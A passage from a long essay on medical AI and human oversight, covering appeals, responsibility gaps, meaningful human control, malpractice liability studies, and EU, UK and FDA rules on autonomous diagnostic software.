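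His argument is strong against the demand to know how a machine works, but patients often need to question a decision and correct mistakes in it. A patient who takes lithium cannot learn its mechanism, but she can ask what the trials found, whether they included people like her, and what will happen if she stops. A machine could answer those questions too. She can also point out a mistake, such as her kidneys being wrongly recorded as healthy. She could not do that if she were given only a score of 0.83.

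Explanations can also help designers. London discusses a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and rated those with asthma as lower risk than other patients. The rating was correct, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the score to decide who could go home might have discharged asthmatic patients who would die without intensive care. London argues that hospitals should use a system only for the exact task it was tested on. That rule would have prevented the harm if someone noticed that predicting deaths under current care is a different task from deciding who needs care. Seeing what the system had learned about asthma makes the difference much easier to notice.

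Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretable medical AI against the charge that preferring it is a "lethal prejudice". *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts less, arguing that an approximate explanation produced after the machine's answer can help clinicians understand the system and justify their decisions. It also claims that such explanations can make clinicians who work with AI more accurate, but the trials of biased or mistaken AI advice give little support for this.

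Language models have made the second step of the argument harder to assess, because they can generate reasons for almost anything on request, and those reasons may have little to do with what produced the answer. People also justify their decisions after the fact, as London notes, so this is not clearly a reason to prefer the clinician.

Requiring a person to sign each decision doesn't guarantee that a person supplied the reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan for unemployment claims in Nevada. Software would read the hearing transcript and documents, analyse them, and recommend approving, denying or changing the claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and sign it if they agreed. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee can hardly check a long transcript in five minutes, so the claimant might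 receive signed reasons that no person had worked through.

In a 2025 review of the debate, Blackman finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This suggests that a clinician can make up for the missing explanation, but she can do so only if she has her own grounds for judging the answer, such as an examination of the patient. If she just passes on a score she does not understand, the patient is no better able to question it.

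### Being judged by a person

Some people would object to a machine's decision even if it were accurate and came with good reasons. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. On this view, being judged by another person is a form of respect that high-stakes decisions require, so a machine should not make them.

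In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examined and rejected this and several other justifications for a legal right to a human decision. His article is about governments that hand out benefits or punishments, but much of it also applies to hospitals.

Huq doubts that human judgement is more respectful than a machine's. A person who applies for welfare may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger, who ranks her in a few minutes and may dislike her. She might prefer an impersonal decision that nobody witnesses. Some patients probably feel the same about decisions involving addiction or sexual health.

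A human judge can show mercy, and a patient or prisoner may hope for an exception that no formula would allow. Huq replies that, by definition, nobody is entitled to mercy, so it cannot be the basis of a right. Discretion can also make treatment less equal. After a 2005 Supreme Court decision, US federal judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, which amounted to a simple formula. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply and nearly doubled in some places. Two defendants with the same record could therefore receive different sentences depending on the judge, which is hard to reconcile with respect for either of them.

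The hardest case for Huq comes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq answers that human review of individual cases would not reliably find people like Taylor, would let some people with false stories through, and would take effort away from repairing the system for everyone. He proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that also protects privacy, equality and fair procedure, rather than a right to a human decision.

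This is convincing as policy for a large number of claims, but it would have been little comfort to Taylor while she waited for better software. She needed someone with the authority to correct her file. But that person could have stepped in after the machine's decision and did not need to approve everyone else's file.

Huq's claim that machines may be more dignified is also partly a guess about how people would feel. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* predicts that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI. If that happens, respect would become a weaker argument for a human decision, because part of the insult is being treated in a way that one's society considers careless.

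Huq would not use machines for decisions that require moral judgement, or where there is nothing suitable to predict. Deciding whether to stop life support clearly requires moral judgement. Checking a scan for a bleed does not, and it also involves no judgement of the patient's character, so the argument from respect applies less to radiology than to parole.

### Trust and care

Respect concerns how people ought to be treated, but a hospital also has to consider what its patients will accept:

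1. Patients trust clinicians more than machines and value a clinician's care.
2. Patients who trust whoever is treating them say more about their symptoms and are more likely to follow advice.
3. They would lose that trust and care if a machine decided.
4. Therefore, a clinician should decide.

Surveys suggest that many people want a person involved when AI reads medical images. Ongena and colleagues found in 2021 that the Dutch public did not support AI reading screening mammograms without a radiologist. Most surveyed members of US patient-advocacy groups accepted AI only if a person also read the images. Rozek (2026) reports in *As I See It* that fewer than a third of Americans say they trust AI.

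Rozek also cites OpenAI's claim that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. This does not contradict the figure on distrust, because many of those users live outside the United States, and asking a chatbot about a rash is very different from letting it prescribe. Some may also use it because they cannot get an appointment. Heavy use therefore does not show that people prefer a machine. People who distrust "AI" in general might still accept a particular system that made fewer mistakes than their doctor.

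A more useful survey would offer patients the choice described at the start of this section. They would learn that the machine errs in 2% of cases and the doctor in 5%, and perhaps that the doctor has a six-week waiting list. People answering general questions about trust have to imagine the error rates.

Following public preferences can make decisions less accurate. Huq describes how the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning system that was very good at locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgement in 2018, and its success rate in finding bad pipes fell far below the machine's. If residents distrusted the city, they had a reason to want people they could question, but the defective pipes that the city missed stayed in the ground.

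The third step is the weakest, because one person can provide care while another person or a machine makes the decision. A nurse can sit with a frightened patient whether a doctor or a machine chose the antibiotic. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, ask what care looks like when clinicians deal with data as much as with people. A doctor who spends the appointment typing may already be giving little care, and could give more if a machine took over some of the work. But hospitals might use the time to book more patients instead.

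Wachter and Emanuel disagree about how much of medicine consists of such care and how long patients will want it from a doctor. Neither view requires a doctor to approve a diagnosis the machine would have got right.

Patients' preference for a human decision is a good reason to let them choose a clinician, as in the opening example, but not to impose one on everybody. If 70% of patients want a doctor to decide, a hospital can offer them one and still let the other 30% choose the machine.

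### Patients who have no clinician

Some patients might not be able to afford this choice. Wachter forecasts that care from AI alone will become an "economy class", while wealthier patients keep their doctors. Sandle (2026), in *AI and healthcare*, replies that the more important question may be whether AI can bring good medical expertise to more people.

Many patients now have no clinician for AI to replace. Rozek describes rural hospitals closing, specialists with no appointments for months, and people who ignore pain until it becomes unbearable. In *Infinite Healthcare*, Rughani, Rhee and Yoo (2026) argue that AI would provide much of the care that people now put off or never receive, because the number of clinicians would no longer limit it. They wrote this for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, so their optimism about demand deserves some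 caution. More care can also include tests and treatment that people do not need.

Suppose 1,000 people in a district need a diagnosis, and the local doctors have time to see 600. At the error rates in the opening example, the doctors diagnose 570 correctly, and the other 400 people get no diagnosis. If the machine diagnoses those 400, it gets 392 right. Requiring a doctor to approve every diagnosis would prevent this unless each approval took very little time, in which case the review would probably be a formality.

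In this example, the "economy class" patients get fewer wrong diagnoses than the wealthier patients, who pay for human company. In reality, the wealthier patients could get fewer errors if the software was trained on data from large city hospitals and works less well in a rural clinic. But for someone with no doctor, the fair comparison is with no care, and a system that is worse than a good doctor can still be much better than no care. According to KFF's *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn*, Wachter himself argues that AI does not need to be perfect.

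Critics worry that once a cheap service exists, an insurer or government could move the other 600 to it as well and stop paying for doctors. In *If You Can't Afford a Doctor, Big Tech Has a "Solution"*, Pari and Eve attribute the shortage to political decisions such as cuts to insurance subsidies. They object that technology companies profit from it by collecting the medical records of people who have nowhere else to go. On this view, AI care makes the shortage easier to tolerate and so less likely to end.

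That is a serious objection to using AI as an excuse for cuts, but it does not justify leaving 400 people without a diagnosis while politicians argue about subsidies. A health service could allow AI-only care for people who would otherwise wait months, and guarantee everyone else the right to see a doctor. The guarantee would have to be enforceable, because the health service would save a lot of money by breaking it.

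### Deciding, explaining and hearing appeals

Much of the human work that these arguments support is separate from making the decision. Someone has to help Marcus work out what he wants, explain a diagnosis to a frightened patient, and correct Catherine Taylor's file. A hospital could employ people for all of this while a machine decided most cases.

The same distinction applies to proposed legal rights. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, distinguishes three rights: to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, to opt out and have a person decide instead, and to exclude machines from certain decisions. Only the last would require a person to decide every case. Taylor's case supports a right to contest, and patients' preferences support a right to opt out. The case for excluding machines is strongest for moral judgements, such as whether to stop life support,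 though a machine could still estimate the patient's chances of recovery.

Appeals can also make better use of a reviewer's time. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions, 9,800 right and 200 wrong. Reviewing them all improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more than 49 times as likely to fix a wrong decision as to spoil a right one. Suppose instead that she reviews only appeals, and that half of the people with wrong decisions appeal, along with 2% of the others. She then has 296 cases to read, 100 wrong and 196 right, and improves accuracy if she is at least twice as likely to fix a wrong decision as to spoil a right one.

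Relying on appeals to find wrong decisions works only if the people who receive them are much more likely to appeal than others. Huq suspects that wealth and education will often determine who appeals. If nothing else does, appealed decisions are no more likely to be wrong than the rest, and poorer people get fewer corrections.

Another difficulty in medicine is that patients may not know they have a reason to appeal. Taylor knew that she had been refused housing and could tell that the reason was false, whereas a patient whose scan shows a bleed that the software missed goes home believing that she is well.

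## Who answers for a wrong decision

Suppose the woman whose bleed the software missed collapses at home two days later and survives with severe brain damage. Her family will want to know who is responsible. If a radiologist signed the report, the hospital can give them that person's name. If the software cleared the scan alone, the hospital may tell them only that the system made an error. Many people think this is reason enough to have a person make every high-stakes decision, because somebody must answer for a mistake and a machine cannot.

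To answer for a mistake can mean any of four things:

- Causing the harm means having contributed to it. The software's wrong answer did, and so did the hospital's decision to buy the software.
- Being blameworthy means having done wrong when one could have known and acted better.
- Owing an explanation means having to tell the family what happened and what will change.
- Owing compensation means having to pay for the woman's care and lost income.

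Causing harm, being to blame for it and having to pay for it can fall on different parties. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle causes harm but is not to blame for it, and the hospital may have to pay. The woman's family could get an explanation and money from the hospital even if nobody there had looked at her scan. Blame is harder to assign, and most of the philosophical debate is about it.

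### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the idea into an argument against autonomous weapons. Together they give this argument:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough knowledge and control to prevent it.
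2. The makers of a learned system cannot predict or control everything it does.
3. Its operators cannot either.
4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
5. Therefore, some of the harm it does is nobody's responsibility.
6. It is wrong to give a machine life-and-death decisions if nobody would be responsible for the deaths.

Matthias starts with ordinary products. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. A learned system can do harm that neither its user nor its maker could have foreseen, especially if it keeps learning while in use. One of his examples is a program for detecting lung cancer cells, used in places with no senior pathologist. Its makers set it to miss as few cancers as possible, which leads to more false alarms. Matthias argues that they chose the less dangerous error, so they are not to blame when it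 diagnoses a healthy patient with cancer.

In a footnote, Matthias rejects the idea of having an expert verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it. The program is meant for places without an expert, and a place that had one would not need the program. This argument overlooks hospitals that have some radiologists but not enough. Still, it shows that keeping a human in the loop closes the responsibility gap partly by giving up the machine's intended purpose.

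Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who could not predict what the aircraft would learn, or the commander, who did not control its choice. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense unless it could suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders don't control but are too young to be held responsible. Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, because even an enemy is owed someone who will answer for his death.

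The argument is weaker for medical software. Sparrow himself compares existing weapons to long-range artillery, whose commander accepts the risk that some shells will miss. Diagnostic software is much more like artillery than like a child soldier. A hospital cannot know which scans the software will misread, but it can find out that the software misreads about five in 1,000 and which kinds of bleed it tends to miss. Matthias rightly objects that a statistic cannot rule out a particular error, but people are often to blame for taking known risks. A hospital that neglects its backup generator cannot predict which patient will die in a power cut, but it is still to blame for the death.

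If the hospital tested the software properly and it made fewer errors than the radiologists, there may be nobody to blame for the missed bleed. This already happens in medicine, for example when a patient dies from a rare reaction to an anaesthetic that a careful doctor chose correctly. Matthias himself gives a similar case, in which a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of his own, and society bears the cost. A harm that is nobody's fault is not in itself unjust, but it becomes so if the family receives neither an explanation nor any help.

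### Sharing responsibility or accepting it in advance

One reply to the argument is that several parties can share responsibility even if none of them controlled the outcome alone. The developer knows how it trained the software, the hospital knows its patients, and the radiologist may know something about this patient. The developer can be blamed for hiding poor test results, the hospital for skipping a local test, and the radiologist for ignoring a bleed she saw. The risk is that each will blame the other two, and the family will have to work out which of them to sue.

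Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest a way to avoid this. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war, but argue that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. A hospital or its medical director could do the same for diagnostic software.

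This would give the family someone who must explain and pay. It would also be fairer than blaming a commander who never agreed to take the risk, though a director who would lose her job for refusing has not really volunteered either. It is less clear that a promise can make someone blameworthy. A woman who agrees to take the blame for her brother's speeding can pay his fine, but she is not to blame for the speeding because she wasn't driving. The director would be to blame only for her own choices, such as approving the software without good evidence.

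### Meaningful human control

The demand for "meaningful human control" came from debates about autonomous weapons, and many governments accepted it before anyone had defined it well. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions that any system under such control must meet. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may lack the information or the options to affect what matters.

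Their first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the human reasons relevant in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. They describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Software that looks for bleeding in head scans could fail in the same way if it learned to recognise the scanner that a hospital uses for its sickest patients.

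The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. They need not be present when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

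A radiologist might approve 300 of the software's reports in an eight-hour shift, or one every 96 seconds. The test for tracking is what she would do if one of the scans showed a kind of bleed the software cannot recognise. If she would notice it and change the report, she makes the whole arrangement more responsive to what matters. If she would sign anyway, her review is nominal, and the arrangement produces the same result as the software alone.

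She probably meets only half of the tracing condition. She knows that people will blame her, because her name is on the report. But she doesn't understand what the software can do unless somebody has told her which bleeds it misses and how well it works on this hospital's patients. The head of imaging, who tested the software and chose its threshold, may meet both halves without opening a scan.

Under tracing, the manager who set the target is also partly responsible for a bleed missed on the 280th scan if he knew that nobody could read 300 properly in a shift. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A radiologist who accepted the target without protest may therefore share the blame, but only if she was free to refuse it.

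Approving every case is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. Meaningful control also doesn't make a system safe. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon has it under control. A hospital could likewise have control of poor software that it knowingly bought to save money. In both cases, it would still be clear whom to blame.

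### A person kept in the loop to take the blame

If the radiologist cannot realistically catch the software's errors, the main effect of her signature may be to make her the person the family sues. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems, and their media coverage, to see where the blame went. The title refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. This can happen by accident or by design.

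Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) give a similar warning about medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*. They fear that clinicians will bear the legal liability for errors they have little control over.

The hospital or its insurer usually pays when a patient sues, but *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that the lawsuit still harms the clinician professionally and personally. It also argues that if only clinicians, hospitals and their insurers are liable, developers have no reason to make their systems better than profit requires. Regulators can stop a bad doctor from practising, but the article finds no comparable way to weed out bad software companies.

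The second ground matters more for patients. Suppose 300 hospitals use the same software, and each pays $1 million a year for the harm its errors cause. Halving the errors would save $150 million a year. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would spend $50 million to achieve this. A single hospital would save only $500,000 a year, and could not rewrite the software.

### What mock jurors think of disagreeing with AI

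Few court cases have tested any of this, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. In an experiment described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Each read one of five versions of the case, four of which involved AI. They were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had also missed the problem than if it had found it. Brown University warns that a radiologist who misses something the AI found could be worse off than one who had no AI.

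Telling participants how often the AI was wrong reduced this penalty, and they were right to consider that information. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the software flags 90% of the bleeds and 20% of the clear scans. It will raise 45 correct alarms and 190 false ones, so a radiologist who dismisses an alarm is usually right. A juror who hears only about the bleed the software caught cannot know this.

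Hindsight already makes missed abnormalities hard to defend in court. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once somebody has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it too and are reluctant to excuse a trained reader for missing it. Software that marks abnormalities on the image points them out in advance, and may leave a permanent record of having done so.

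The same research team then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects the verdict, in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. In this version, the AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Participants sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (74.7%) when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, but in only 74 of 140 (52.9%) when he had read it both before and after. They were therefore about 41% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, and Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* rounds this up to "almost 50%".

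The experiment can't show whether jurors were impressed by the second reading or by the radiologist forming his own view first. Either way, the extra reading may protect the radiologist more than the patient, since clinicians who commit to a judgement first do not seem to diagnose better. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026) that practices face a trade-off between reading time and legal risk.

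Treatment decisions show a similar pattern. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to rate, from 1 to 7, how reasonable a physician's decision was after the physician accepted or rejected an AI's advice. The physician gave a woman with ovarian cancer either a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy, and she came to harm in every version. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries.

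| Average rating by | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

All three groups rated the same dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, though two of the six differences were small enough to be due to chance. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that fear of lawsuits need not stop physicians from using AI. But the results are a problem for human review, which depends on reviewers' willingness to disagree. Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology experiments, told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing with AI and being wrong push radiologists to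 go along with it. If a radiologist goes along with a false alarm, the patient has to undergo tests that the radiologist thinks are unnecessary.

The participants judged short written cases alone, without lawyers, expert witnesses or other jurors, so real verdicts could differ. The penalties in the chemotherapy study were also modest, and even the lowest average was on the reasonable side of the scale. In practice, radiologists may get used to the risk. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports that radiologists in the UK's National Health Service who were at first wary of disagreeing with a chest X-ray program soon became comfortable overriding it. Patients consulted in the same evaluation expected tolerance of errors to fall as people trusted the software more.

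### Who pays

Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible for harm involving AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be responsible, and the same share favoured splitting responsibility with the manufacturer. The law differs between countries, but three parties can usually be held liable.

| Who pays | When they may have to pay | What they can do to prevent the next error |
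|---|---|---|
| Clinician | She used the software's advice negligently | Read more carefully, if she has time |
| Hospital | Its staff were negligent, or it chose, set up or altered the software badly | Change the threshold or staffing, or stop using the software |
| Developer | The software was defective, or made the decision alone when used as intended | Correct the software for every hospital |

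Whether the developer or the clinician is liable often depends on how autonomous the tool is. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a review, states the principle that the developer is liable for an autonomous tool that a hospital uses correctly. If the tool only assists, the clinician is liable even if the AI made the error, because she could have judged the case herself. This is reasonable if she could have, but not if she had 96 seconds and no way to examine the patient.

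The principle also gives developers a reason to keep a person in the loop whether or not it helps patients. A company can call its software an assistant, require a doctor's signature on every output, and leave the doctor's side to pay for its mistakes. If it sells the same software as autonomous, it takes on the risk itself, so it has to be confident that the software works.

Some companies want their AI to act autonomously without being liable for the harm it causes. Doctronic's AI agent renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot, where doctors review only the early cases. The company's terms of service disclaim liability for harm its products cause, as the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello points out in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. A court might refuse to enforce such a term, but a patient who believes it is binding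 may never sue. Once the doctors stop reviewing cases, the disclaimer could leave a harmed patient with no one to compensate them.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, rules out this kind of disclaimer. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. Judges must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release, so a developer can't simply argue that the machine has changed since then, as in Matthias's examples.

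Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. Patients in a country that misses the deadline generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Software already on the market stays under the older rules, which date from 1985 and leave more room to dispute whether software is a product.

The directive could still leave a patient's family without compensation. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and nobody is entitled to expect software that never misses a bleed. If the software performed as well as its developer had promised, and better than the radiologists, a court might find no defect. The woman's family would then get nothing from the developer, and nothing from the hospital unless somebody there had been negligent. A human in the loop would not reliably help them either, because a radiologist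 can miss a faint bleed without being negligent.

A compensation fund could pay injured patients without anyone having to prove who was at fault. Hospitals or developers would pay into it through a small fee on each automated decision. If one scan in 20,000 led to a payment of $1 million, the fee would be $50 a scan. To keep developers' incentive to improve their software, the fund could charge more for software that harms more patients.

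### The power to change or stop the system

None of the four kinds of answering requires a person to have approved the woman's scan. The hospital can investigate and explain what happened, and a fund or insurer can pay. If someone is to blame, it may be whoever ignored a warning or set an impossible target.

A clinician who reviews single cases also can't easily prevent the next error. Suppose the software misses 12 bleeds of the same kind in a year, and 40 radiologists share the reviewing. Most will have signed none of those reports, and the rest probably only one, so each miss will look like bad luck. Only someone who sees all the results can notice the pattern, and that person can do little without the authority to raise the software's sensitivity or switch it off.

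Accountability therefore requires a named party with that authority more than a human decision in each case. The party should be publicly named before anything goes wrong, and it needs data on the system's performance and the money or insurance to pay for harm. Otherwise the hospital will only have shifted the blame to someone more senior who also has little control. A "head of AI safety" who needs the finance director's permission to suspend the software is in much the same position as a radiologist with 96 seconds.

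The strongest objection is that individual blame makes people careful, and that an institution which budgets for lawsuits may stop caring about the patients behind them. This risk is real, and it is a reason to hold individual managers and engineers responsible for decisions they control, such as releasing an update without testing it. It is also a good reason to keep blaming a clinician who had the time and information to catch an error and didn't bother to look, but not to blame one who never had a realistic chance.

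## Laws and trials that set how far medical AI may act alone

A hospital could be accountable for a missed bleed even if no radiologist had opened the scan, but the law may not allow it to leave scans to a machine. Some laws restrict decisions that machines make alone, and a hospital might try to comply by having someone approve every report without reading it. Some regulators, however, have begun to let machines act without a person's approval, under conditions they relax as results come in.

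### Decisions "based solely" on a machine

In the European Union, the main limit is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data, which require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

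Article 22 therefore does not require a person in every medical decision. A patient could agree to let software alone read her scan, and she would keep the right to ask for human intervention and to contest the result.

If the patient has not agreed, the hospital needs enough human involvement for the decision not to be "solely" automated. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, token human review does not exempt a decision from Article 22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

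The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A person refused a loan had asked SCHUFA how it calculated their credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could refuse to explain the score on the grounds that it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

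By the same reasoning, if radiologists approve nearly everything the software produces, a court might treat the software's score as the decision. The ruling concerned credit, so how far it extends to diagnosis is uncertain. It would also be hard to apply to very accurate software, because a careful radiologist would agree with the software nearly as often as one who never looks at the scan. A court would have to ask what each radiologist examined and how long she had.

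### Overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the system as well as the decision. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI, which includes many medical devices, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, their tendency to rely on the machine too much.

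The article requires a person to approve each case only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For a head scan, a radiologist who monitors the system and can intervene could be enough.

Nominal review could satisfy much of Article 14, because most of the article's requirements concern what a system's design lets a reviewer do. A maker can provide a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and the radiologist can still approve 300 reports without reading them. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy, as the Pakistani trial of trained physicians showed.

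Another article of the Act requires the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The Act sets no minimum time per report, but a target of one every 96 seconds would be hard to defend under that duty.

Hospitals and manufacturers do not have to meet these requirements yet. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

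### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with a more explicit test. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

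The Act made it easier to automate many decisions, provided that people can still get a human to intervene and can contest the result. It kept tighter limits on decisions that use health data, so hospitals in Britain gained less freedom than lenders there did.

Nominal review is plainly not "meaningful" involvement, but the word does not settle harder cases. Suppose one radiologist looks at each of 400 scans for ten seconds, while another carefully reads the 20 most suspicious and approves the other 380 unread. Both are involved to some degree, and the second may catch more errors.

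The European and British rules also share a weakness. They depend on whether a reviewer could change the outcome, but not on whether her changes improve it. A radiologist who often overrides an accurate machine looks meaningfully involved, even if most of her overrides are mistakes.

### Devices that already act alone

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software returns an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months. In a trial with 900 patients, it found about 87% of those with more than mild disease and cleared about 90% of the others.

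A sensitivity of 87% would be alarming in a test for bleeding in the skull, but it is easier to accept here because the disease usually develops slowly and next year's screening gives the software another chance to detect it. A specialist also examines everyone the software refers, so only the negative results go unreviewed, and errors in those have the most time to be discovered.

The device is now called LumineticsCore and has competitors that also work without a clinician reading the images. The best argument for it is that more patients get screened. In a randomised trial that Wolf and colleagues published in 2024, every young person with diabetes who was offered AI screening during a clinic visit completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist. Much of that difference probably came from not needing a second appointment, but the clinic could offer a result on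 the spot only because no specialist had to read the images.

Insulin dosing allows a different kind of autonomy. UpDoc's software adjusts a patient's insulin within limits that a clinician has set. For example, the clinician might let it raise the dose by at most two units every three days and require it to stop if blood sugar falls too low. The software makes each change on its own, but the clinician's limits cap the size of any error.

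In 2023, Nayak and colleagues tested a voice assistant based on this principle with 32 patients who had type 2 diabetes. Those who used it reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, while the comparison group took more than 56. The trial was too small to reveal much about rare dangers such as severe low blood sugar. But patients have to wait when a doctor must approve every small change, so requiring that approval could do harm even if the doctor never made a mistake.

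### Grading autonomy and harm

These devices do one narrow task each. Language models can do many, and the FDA has not yet decided how to regulate the medical devices built on them. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which grades each function of a device by how much harm a wrong output could do and by how independently the software acts. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four grades of independence. Applied to the head scan, they might look like this:

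- Non-directive software shows the radiologist background information about bleeds.
- Action-directing software advises her to report a bleed.
- Action-taking software under a professional's supervision sends the report while she monitors it.
- Fully autonomous software sends the report with nobody monitoring.

The approach is sensible because neither grade is enough on its own. Fully autonomous software that chooses an acne cream may be safer than software that only advises a surgeon. But the third grade depends on how good the supervision is. Unless the FDA examined the quality of that supervision, a developer could move its product to a lower-risk grade by adding a physician who approves everything.

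The paper also considers testing devices in a way loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. A device would first take standard tests of knowledge and safety. The developer would then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice, for example with actors playing patients or by running the software in a clinic without letting it affect care. The second step matters because a model with better exam scores does not always give safer advice, as the NOHARM results showed.

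The FDA may also accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. She adds that the paper does not explain how a developer should set the pass mark for software whose answers vary.

The law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's discussion paper does not specify how much evidence each combination of autonomy and harm would require, or which software counts as a medical device. The FDA asked for comments by 19 October 2026. Formal rules could take years, since the main guidance on medical AI came long after the agency's first discussion paper on the subject in 2019.

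### Licensing software like a doctor

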